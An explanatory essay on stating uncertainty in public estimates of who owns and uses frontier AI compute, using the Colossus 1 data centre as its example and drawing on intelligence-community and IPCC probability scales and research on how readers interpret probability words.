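# Communicating uncertainty in open-source estimates of who controls frontier AI compute

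## What does it mean to control AI compute, and who estimates it?

Compute is the processing capacity of chips specialised for artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier developers, run hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a small city. They disclose only partial information about how many chips there are, who owns them and who uses them. Independent researchers estimate the rest from satellite images, building permits, company filings and press reports, and publish estimates that they keep updating for policymakers, other researchers and the public. Much of the difficulty lies in stating exactly what they are claiming and how sure they are of it.

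Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows why the second part is hard. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group's public database, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user. SpaceXAI is the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. Anthropic develops the Claude models, which compete with SpaceXAI's Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, that it had signed an agreement to use all of the site's capacity. It is therefore unclear which company controls Colossus 1.

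### The roles inside "control"

The word covers at least six roles, and a different party can fill each of them.

| Role | What the party holds | At Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facility owner | The building or site, and possibly none of the chips inside | SpaceX, by its own account |
| Operator | The daily running of power, cooling and hardware | SpaceX, by its own account |
| Chip owner | The AI hardware | SpaceXAI |
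| User | The AI work that runs on the chips, often under a rental contract | Anthropic |
| Financier | A loan, lease or share that pays for the building or the chips | Hard to tell from outside |
| Government | Legal authority over the site | Local, state and federal authorities |

Even the rows that look settled are somewhat uncertain. SpaceX says in its *S-1/A*, the June 2026 version of the prospectus for its share listing, that it owns and operates its "data center clusters", but this does not by itself establish who owns the land under them. Epoch AI cautions in *AI Chip Owners*, its dataset on who owns the world's AI chips, that outside investors may own part of the compute it credits to a technology company, often through a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists to hold one asset). It says this is true of some of xAI's data centres. The news site SpaceWar also reports a compute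 lease under which SpaceX will pay about $20.2 billion to Valor, a firm run by a SpaceX board member. If that lease covers chips in Memphis, the entry "chip owner: SpaceXAI" needs a footnote about it.

Governments seldom appear in ownership tables, but they can stop a site from running. SpaceX tells investors it needs zoning, building, air-quality and wastewater permits, including air permits for gas turbines. If an authority refused the turbine permit, less power would be available to the chips, regardless of who was renting them.

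Of these roles, people most often confuse the chip owner and the user, because each has a kind of control that the other lacks. For example, Anthropic has the right to use SpaceX's computing capacity and keeps control of its own models and data, but SpaceX told investors that it can reallocate the capacity to its own projects later if needed. Under the contract as SpaceX describes it, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but after the first three months either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

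Outsiders have had to piece these terms together from shifting accounts. The prospectus passage that the blogger Simon Willison copied out on 20 May includes the 90 days' notice but no initial three-month period (Willison, 2026). According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic From SpaceX's Data Center*, Musk called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side "thereafter", and added that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The contract could end after about six months under the June wording, or after about nine on a literal reading of Musk's post. Reuters later saw Anthropic's listing documents, which put the contract at up to $84.5 billion with the notice period unchanged, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report on the Reuters story.

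Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The companies' press release had no such clause, and it is unclear whether the contract has one (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*).

Who controls Colossus 1 depends on whether the question is about current use or future decisions. The chips are serving Anthropic's models this month, but SpaceX will decide what they do in 2028. Either company can end the agreement, and if one does, the chips stay with SpaceX in Memphis. Anthropic would still have other compute if it lost Colossus 1, since it also rents, or has agreed to rent, capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.

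### The units: chips, H100-equivalents and watts

Size has the same trouble as control, since one site can have several correct sizes. Colossus 1 holds three types of Nvidia chip: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer B200s, on the figures Epoch AI uses. That makes 230,000 chips, but a B200 does far more work than an H100. To compare unlike chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). They take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second (8-bit numbers are a low-precision format common in AI), divide it by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips:

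H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

For a site with several types of chip, estimators convert each type to H100 equivalents (H100e) and add up the results. At Colossus 1, the H100s and H200s count one for one, giving 200,000 H100e, and the 30,000 B200s add another 76,000, or about 2.5 each. "230,000 chips" and "276,000 H100e" therefore describe the same hardware. The unit ignores memory and networking, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 although it has more memory.

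Electrical power is the other common measure of size. IT power is the capacity available to servers, networking and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and the building's other loads, so it is larger. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Anthropic announced "more than 300 megawatts" without specifying which kind, and Epoch AI notes that this is "presumably IT power". SpaceX reports about 1.0 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of "compute power" across its two Colossus sites, plus further capacity for running the data centres. "Compute power" is not a standard term, but it probably also means IT power.

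Some datasets give a still smaller quantity, the rated power of the chips alone. According to Epoch AI, a whole data centre typically draws roughly twice that, so a reader who mistakes chip power for facility power will be off by about a factor of two even if the estimate is accurate.

### What a probability and a 90% interval mean

When Roytburg asked about the Anthropic contract, the investor Gene Munster put the chance that it would still exist in two years at 80%. If Munster made a hundred such judgements at 80% and judged well, about eighty would prove true. The contract ending next spring would not by itself show that he was wrong. Testing someone's calibration, or how well their stated probabilities match how often the statements come true, requires many judgements. The 80% also doesn't measure the quality of the evidence behind it, which intelligence agencies grade separately as confidence.

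Estimators usually express uncertainty about a quantity with a 90% interval, a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1,743,000 H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1,251,000 to 2,185,000. The first number is the median, meaning that Epoch AI thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below it.

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo models to produce such ranges for its ownership figures. It runs a calculation many times, each time drawing uncertain inputs, such as Nvidia's total output or one company's share of it, from a spread of plausible values. It then reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. These ranges can reflect only the uncertainties built into the model. Where Epoch AI gives no range, as with the 276,000 H100e at Colossus 1, that does not mean the figure is certain. For the ownership dataset,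 Epoch AI says that a missing range means it has no probabilistic model for the figure.

Overlapping ranges are also easy to misread. If an analyst overestimates Nvidia's total output, the estimates for all of Nvidia's customers will be too high, but their ranking may still be right. This may be why Epoch AI can call Anthropic "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in 2025 even though their ranges overlap.

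### Who publishes estimates, and from what evidence

Epoch AI publishes the main open datasets on AI compute, which have different starting points. One of them, *AI data centers*, starts from buildings and relies on satellite images and permits. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites, which Epoch AI estimated to hold about 44% of the world's AI compute. For Colossus 1, the analysts also used company statements, a post by Musk that broke down the chip types, and a model that infers power from visible cooling equipment. The entry names Anthropic as a user from 1 June 2026. Epoch AI assumed that date because Anthropic had promised access "within the month", and no outsider saw its work start.

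Epoch AI bases its chip sales dataset on financial disclosures to investors by Nvidia and other chip sellers, along with analysts' estimates and press reports. The chip owners dataset then divides those chips among buyers. Sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, so a chip can enter the data weeks or months before it is running anywhere. The totals for China exclude smuggled chips.

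Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the newest dataset, estimates the compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It relies first on developers' own disclosures of power capacity, where they exist, and then on financial filings, analysts' estimates and data centre research. The width of its ranges varies with the evidence available for each company. SpaceXAI's range is 551,000 to 700,000 H100e. Google DeepMind's is much wider, at about 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders can only guess how Google splits its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

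Other groups track the same data centres for other purposes. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells access to a data centre model. Its analysts reported in *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) that they had identified more than 9 GW of capacity for SpaceX's 2027 plans. Only subscribers get the site-by-site notes, so most readers cannot check them. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) maps Anthropic's compute commitments to estimate the company's emissions, which could reach 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028.

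### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about definitions

That emissions figure attributes to Anthropic capacity that other companies largely own. Epoch AI's owners dataset instead attributes rented compute to the company that rents it out. Neither method is wrong. Counted by usage, Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e in December 2025, but counted by ownership it had almost none. Two analysts who agree on who owns and uses every chip could therefore differ by more than a million H100e over "Anthropic's compute".

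Disagreement over whether renting counts as control is about definitions, so satellite images can't settle it. The number of chips in Memphis is a factual question. Anthropic's announcement gave over 220,000, earlier reports add up to 230,000, and a delivery record would resolve the difference. Analysts can use a probability to express uncertainty about the chip count, but they have to choose a definition of control and state it. Otherwise, if they write "There is a 60% chance that Anthropic controls Colossus 1," readers can't tell whether the doubt is about the contract or the meaning of "controls."

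Some questions about control are factual even though they look definitional. For example, whether Musk can reclaim the chips based on his own judgement of harm to humanity depends on the terms of the contract, which a few people know.

### One sentence, six claims

News stories and briefings include statements like "Company X controls a 1 GW cluster with 500,000 chips," a sentence that contains at least six claims.

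1. The chips form one cluster. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic covers about 325,000 chips, but across two sites, and anyone who placed them all in Colossus 1 would overstate it by about 100,000.
2. The cluster has 1 GW, of IT power or facility power or chip power.
3. It holds 500,000 physical chips and not 500,000 H100e. If they were all B200s, they would come to nearly 1.3 million H100e.
4. The chips can run now. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 stood at 276,000 H100e in July 2025, dropped to 209,000 in September, when satellite images showed that some of the cooling units had gone, and returned to 276,000 in November. The chips probably never left the building.
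5. Company X fills a particular role, such as chip owner or user.
6. It fills that role for the whole cluster. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 but shares Colossus 2 with SpaceX, which trains Grok 5 there.

If the writer is 90% sure of each of six claims and the claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. In practice the claims tend to depend on one another, since analysts often estimate the number of chips from the power, so the chance is somewhere between 53% and 90%.

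## What do official standards say about expressing likelihood and confidence?

Intelligence analysts faced the same problem as today's trackers long before AI data centres existed. They studied buildings from the air, worked out who used them and what for, and had to tell someone how sure they were. Their best-known failure to convey that certainty came in 1951, and was caused by the wording of a judgement rather than the evidence for it.

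In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded in National Intelligence Estimate 29-51 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its satellites was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that had agreed to the phrase, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the rest of the board. One member had been thinking of about 20 to 80 and another of 80 to 20, with the others somewhere in between.

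The board members had agreed on a sentence but meant different things by it. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether those from the previous five months had the same flaw. The invasion never came, but we can't tell from a single outcome which board member had judged badly, and nobody had written down any odds to score.

### Kent's five bands and the "poets"

Kent used an aerial photograph of an airfield to explain what analysts can and can't know. The length of the runway, 10,000 feet, is close to fact. Kent put the likelihood that the airfield is military at about 90%, an inference from the aircraft parked there and the look of the support buildings. Whether the owner will lengthen the runway may be unknowable, because the owner may not have decided. Similarly, an analyst can count the cooling units on a data centre's roof and infer who the tenant is,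 but may not be able to know whether the site will expand next year, because nobody may have decided yet.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, listed eleven phrases and gave each its own odds. They dropped this version because the evidence seldom justified such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. For the replacement, they started from the numbers instead of the phrases and used five bands.

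| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent kept "possible" off the chart, reserving it for important things that were neither certain nor impossible but to which an analyst could attach no odds. He also banned modifiers, which ruled out "serious possibility". David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other terms. But even "probable" had rival official meanings. Aerial photograph interpreters used "possible" when the evidence favoured one function over the others, which Kent would have called "probable", and they used "probable"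 for what he called "almost certain". Because "probable" has been used in both senses, anyone who uses it when interpreting satellite images of data centres ought to attach a number.

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the chart and some laughed at it. Opponents he called the "poets" argued that prose about speculative matters can only convey a general sense, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Accepted synonyms also kept multiplying, and drafters would not tell the director of the CIA that he couldn't use a phrase he had just written in. Kent gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. The CIA's editors later wrote, above a reprint of his essay, that his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail".

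### Three official scales

Governments eventually adopted something close to the chart. After the attacks of September 2001 and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required reviews of how well US intelligence agencies expressed uncertainty, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, replaced it with a new version, *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI amended the directive in December 2022 to make its ombudsman for analysis more independent, and later to require annual training, but the text online in May 2025 still had the 2015 likelihood scale.

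British analysts use the Probability Yardstick. The current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, also uses it in public updates on the war in Ukraine. The third scale is used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out.

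| United States (ICD 203) | United Kingdom (Yardstick) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
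| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The same word can cover different probabilities on each scale, so the same estimate can get different labels. A 60% judgement is "likely" to an American or British analyst and "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. A 40% judgement is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Kent had warned that "unlikely" sounds more dismissive than the analyst intends when there is a 30% chance of something serious, and the American "unlikely" now covers probabilities up to 45%.

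The IPCC bands also nest inside one another. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, whereas in the American standard it stops at 80%.

Adjacent bands in the American standard, ICD 203, share endpoints, so Gene Munster's 80% chance that Anthropic's contract for Colossus 1 would last two years is both "likely" and "very likely". The British standard avoids this overlap by leaving gaps between its bands, which means some numbers have no term. The gaps matter little because the British figures are approximate, and an analyst who works in steps of five percentage points will find a term for every step except 50%. Kent's chart also had a gap, between 12% and 20%.

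The UK government prefers to express likelihood in words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The climate scientists Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a probability range, such as 90–95%, wherever there is enough information to give one. In compute estimates, the UK government's argument is weaker for a chip count, which usually comes from a numerical model, than for a judgement about who a building's tenant is.

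Careful wording matters more than which scale an analyst chooses. ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing its two sets of terms, and those who do must add a note that both express the same probabilities. The British standard from PHIA, the government's professional head of intelligence assessment, permits other wording if the analyst explains what it means. The UK government also objects to sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because the writer hints at a judgement without making one.

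### Confidence as a separate rating

Likelihood refers to how probable an event is, while confidence refers to how well supported the judgement is. Under ICD 203, an analyst's confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI also asks analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and which developments would change it.

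ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have moderate confidence that Company X is likely to be the tenant" breaks the rule. A compliant version is "Company X is likely to be the tenant. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because two suppliers' filings support it but no lease names the company."

A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University (NIU), which the government released in 2024, traces the rule to complaints from senior officials who found statements of confidence confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered drafters of the president's daily brief to state likelihood and confidence separately, and ODNI wrote this into the directive two years later. Stating confidence without likelihood is also unclear. Kristan Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* examines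 an estimate on Iran that gave "high confidence" but no likelihood, so readers could not tell whether the judgement was 60% or 95% likely.

The British rate confidence as High, Moderate or Low on three criteria: the information behind the assessment, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A well-sourced judgement about a fast-moving situation can therefore still receive a lower rating, a point the American directive leaves implicit. A short statement with the rating explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

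IPCC authors assess confidence by grading the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Where the grades allow, they combine them into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence strongest when several independent lines of evidence agree. Estimates of AI compute can easily fail to meet that condition, since two trackers may agree only because both used the same press report.

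The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that authors each write down their own assessment before discussing it. If Kent's board had done this in 1951, its members would have discovered the spread from 20% to 80% before the estimate went out.

The systems differ most when the evidence is poor. American and British analysts can state a likelihood and add that their confidence in it is low. IPCC authors should generally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they needn't mention confidence. With weaker evidence, they report only their confidence, or only the grades for evidence and agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues also insist that authors must never use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

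IPCC authors don't always keep the likelihood and confidence scales separate. A briefing that the Italian climate research centre CMCC gave reviewers in late 2025 reproduces a chapter on the water cycle from the last round of reports. The body of the chapter describes a poleward shift in North Pacific storm tracks as "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50%. The chapter's summary gives the same finding "medium confidence", which under IPCC rules does not express a probability. Scott Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics had also found inconsistent use in the previous round, and that the distinctions between the scales remained unclear.

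The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle, which began in 2023, has so far kept the old rules. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which the organisers wrote for workshops in Reading that February, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. It suggests supplementing the note with more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence and with ideas from GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a body of research. The IPCC has not endorsed the document.

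### Grading the sources

A confidence rating covers a whole judgement, but the judgement usually relies on many reports of uneven quality. Defence and security agencies have graded such reports since the 1940s with the Admiralty Code, a letter followed by a number. The letter, from A to F, rates the source's reliability, with A for "completely reliable" and F for a source that the grader cannot judge. The number, from 1 to 6, rates the information as confirmed by other sources, probably true, possibly true, doubtful, probably false, or impossible to judge. A report marked A3 comes from a completely reliable source and is possibly true. Kent disliked this scale because it put "possibly true" in the middle of a scale of odds, where he thought "possible" did not belong.

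The letter rates the source's reliability and the number rates the information's accuracy. Officers are supposed to assign them independently, since a reliable source can be wrong and an unreliable one can be right. In practice, the two ratings tend to correlate. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), a US Army study, found that officers gave the number more weight than the letter.

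Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found that people also interpret the code less consistently when one of its grades is high and the other low than when the source and the information have similar grades. They asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to rate the accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness of graded information, and had them repeat some ratings to check each person's consistency.

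People who track AI compute often encounter such conflicts. An official company filing that disagrees with satellite images might be graded A4, and two readers, or the same reader on two occasions, could interpret that grade differently. A sentence explaining the conflict would help more than the grade.

### What does "confidence" measure?

NIU found that the 2007 directive had required analysts to state their confidence but had not defined the term. Most US agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but they used different criteria. All of them gave the most weight to sourcing, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

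NIU's paper also questions whether the two ratings can be separated at all, because weak evidence lowers confidence but should also pull the likelihood away from the extremes. In its example of two invented countries, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia and express moderate confidence in that judgement. The paper calls it nonsensical to write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and express low confidence in that judgement, since an analyst with such weak evidence has no grounds for being almost certain.

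Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence*, argue that the trouble comes from using one word for at least three things.

- **Reliability of available evidence** is how good the information is. A signed lease tells an analyst more about a data centre's tenant than an anonymous tip.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how far apart competent people could land after looking at the same material.
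- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much the estimate might move if the analyst learned more, for example from a lease due for publication next week.

The quality of the evidence, the extent of agreement and how far new information could move the estimate can vary independently of one another and of the probability. Before a fair coin is tossed, the evidence is excellent and everyone agrees on 50%, but the result will move the estimate to 0 or 100%. A data centre can also produce the combination that the NIU paper ruled out. If an analyst picks one of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database at random and knows nothing else about it, any particular small start-up almost certainly isn't the tenant. There is almost no evidence about the site and one leaked lease could overturn the estimate, but hardly anyone would dispute it until then. A single label of "high" or "low" would hide some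 of these differences.

In spring 2011, before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, US officials put the chance that he was living there at anything from 30 or 40% to 95%, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser discuss the case in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, where they argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure that is clearer and logically equivalent. For instance, an analyst who gives equal weight to 40% and 80% should act as if the probability were 60%, the average of the two. The spread still matters to someone deciding whether to look for more evidence, which is a reason to report it separately.

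### Two judgements at 60%

Two invented cases show the difference between likelihood and confidence. In one, an analyst estimates whether a data centre will open by its owner's announced date. The analyst has records of 100 comparable sites, 60 of which opened on time, and knows of nothing unusual about this one. In the other, the analyst estimates whether Company X is the tenant. One news story, citing one unnamed source, names the company. The analyst settles on 60%, but one colleague would say 35% and another 85%, and the county will publish the lease next week.

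Under the American rules the analyst would write:

- "The site will probably open on time. We have high confidence in this judgement, because it reflects the record of 100 comparable sites."
- "Company X is probably the tenant. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it relies on one unnamed source, and the lease could reverse it."

If one more comparable site opens on time, the opening estimate rises from 60 in 100 to 61 in 101, or 60.4%. The lease will move the tenant estimate to nearly 100% or nearly zero. Before reading it, the analyst sees a 60% chance that it will confirm the tenant, so the average of the possible estimates is still 60%. Both judgements should therefore get the same weight in a decision that must be made today. If a decision about the tenant can wait a week, it should wait for the lease, but delaying a decision about the opening date would help much less.

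IPCC practice would treat the two cases differently. The opening date would be "about as likely as not", with no mention of confidence. The tenant would get no likelihood, only "limited evidence, low agreement". That protects readers from a poorly supported number but leaves them without an estimate if they have to decide before the lease appears. The American format gives them 60% in both cases, but someone may quote the 60% and drop the sentence about confidence.

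## How do readers interpret probability words, and do numbers work better?

Official scales help only if readers attach roughly the same numbers to the words as the writers do. Researchers have tested this for more than half a century, usually by showing people a word such as "likely" and asking what percentage it stands for. People's answers differ widely, even when the official definitions are one click away.

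### How far apart readers are

NATO intelligence analysts ran an early test because they were worried about miscommunication. *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and Kelly, 1977) describes how they wrote sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that differed only in the qualifier, such as "highly likely", "almost certain" or "we believe". Twenty-three officers, from squadron leader to lieutenant general, gave the percentage they would attach to each sentence if they read it in an intelligence article. They nearly agreed on "better than even", but their answers varied enormously on most of the other phrases and didn't follow Kent's chart, which they knew.

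The handbook also describes a misunderstanding like the one on Kent's board, but between two colleagues. An analyst wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week", meaning a 30% chance. A colleague who had helped prepare the sentence put the chance at 80%. Both thought they agreed until someone asked them for numbers.

Larger experiments on civilians have found a spread similar to that among the 23 officers, who judged only one event. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. One group got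 no definitions, a second could reopen the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range next to each probability word.

A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%, as a probability below 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as below 10%. The test sentences may partly explain these high readings, since half of those with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", as in a claim that cyclones were unlikely not to become more intense.

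The result was similar in other countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a follow-up with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, the public interpreted the IPCC's probability statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

### Why one word produces many numbers

Most people interpret a given probability word fairly consistently. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, one person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance wherever it appears, while another takes it to mean at least 75%. Neither notices the difference, because the word seems clear to both. Budescu and his co-authors call this an illusion of communication.

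"Possible" is the least informative probability word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers tend to take it to mean either "barely possible" or close to 50%. Kent was right to keep it off his chart, since "Company X is possibly the tenant" gives a reader almost no information about how likely that is.

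Readers also pull extreme words towards 50%. Part of the reason may be arithmetical. If "very likely" means above 90%, readers who misinterpret it can only guess too low, so their errors drag the average down. Milder words don't always behave this way. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the US intelligence terms and found that people put "likely" at 73–75% on average, above the 67.5% midpoint of its official band (55–80%), and "unlikely" at 22–29%, below the 32.5% midpoint of its band. In an earlier survey about the IPCC's terms, the averages for the same two words were 54% and 44%, much nearer 50%, even though the IPCC defines both words more extremely than the US standard does.

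Wintle and colleagues suggest that the subject or layout of the two standards might explain this. The IPCC's older table defined "likely" as "> 66%", so readers had to work out the upper limit themselves. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and others in which readers' interpretations moved less towards 50% when the range showed both ends, as in "66–100%".

Readers' interpretations also depend on the event being described. People assign a higher probability to the same word when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, and the severity of the consequences also changes the probability they assign. According to Wintle and colleagues, even weather forecasters who have learned to pair particular numbers with particular phrases vary in their interpretations as much as anyone else when the context changes.

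If an analyst writes that a data centre is "likely" to open on time, a reader who believes that such projects usually run late will take the word to mean a lower probability than a reader with no opinion would. But the analyst has probably already allowed for delays, so the first reader counts them twice. Writing "There is a 65% chance that the site will open on time" reduces this problem, because the reader has to disagree with the figure openly instead of quietly reinterpreting the word.

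The evidence is more mixed on whether readers' political and personal beliefs affect how they interpret probability words. In their 2009 study, Budescu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between volunteers' attitudes to climate change and their interpretations. In their later, larger surveys, interpretations did correlate with ideology and with belief in climate change. Wintle and colleagues found that political orientation, measured with one question, made no difference to participants' best estimates, but the sentences came from intelligence reports, on which people may have had weaker opinions. The strength of readers' opinions about who controls AI compute probably falls somewhere in between. Most readers have no view on who rents a building in Memphis, but investors and officials working on export controls may care a lot.

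#### The direction a phrase carries

Some phrases draw attention to the chance that an event will happen and others to the chance that it won't, even when people assign them the same probability. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told its success was "quite uncertain". A control group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. "Some possibility" prompts readers to think of reasons why the treatment might work, and "quite uncertain" of reasons why it might not.

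This means that a pair of opposite words doesn't divide the scale neatly. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, measure the gap with a simple sum:

D = (average reading of the word) + (average reading of its opposite) − 100

In the benchmark that Petridis and colleagues use, which combines 20 older studies of people, D is −15. This means that readers' average interpretations of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, rather than the 100% expected if the words were mirror images. If readers on average take "likely" to mean 70%, for example, they take "unlikely" to mean 15%. An analyst who writes "Anthropic is likely still renting the site" then conveys a 70% chance that it is still renting, whereas "Anthropic is unlikely to have stopped renting the site" conveys 85%, even though the evidence is the same.

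Negative words also produce more disagreement. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". One explanation is that people get less practice with unlikely events because they pay more attention to what happens than to what doesn't. An easy remedy for trackers is to state the probability that something will happen ("there is a 25% chance that the site will open by June") and to use that framing throughout a report.

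A vague description of an event can also distort how readers interpret its probability. Volunteers in the 2009 experiment interpreted "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues caution that the two events differ in other ways, but recommend using probabilities mainly for precisely defined events. "Operational" and "controls" are similarly vague terms in estimates of AI compute.

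### A table at the back, or a number beside the word

Most organisations with an official scale print it once, in a table, and expect readers to consult it. Wintle and colleagues tested how well this works by giving 924 people, just over half of them in Australia, eight statements from published American intelligence reports. Participants estimated the probability that the report writers meant, along with a minimum and a maximum. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which differed only in how they could find the official numbers.

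They scored each answer by how much the reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader gives 1–15%, the two share 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, so the overlap is about 53%. Ranges that don't touch get a negative score.

| How readers could find the numbers | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
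|---|---|---|
| No numbers | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The table did little, mainly because people didn't look at it. Just under half of the group with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. In the multi-country IPCC study, participants followed the link only about one time in eight. These people were in an experiment about what the words mean, so an official skimming a briefing is unlikely to check the table more often.

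Failing to open the table is only part of the explanation. Among the people who did open it, the average overlap was still only 44%. In the 2009 IPCC experiment, everyone in the second group saw the table and could return to it with a button, yet only 13.5% of their ranges lay wholly within the IPCC's, compared with 6.1% for the group without definitions. Readers seem to fall back on their usual understanding of a word, even shortly after seeing that the author means something else.

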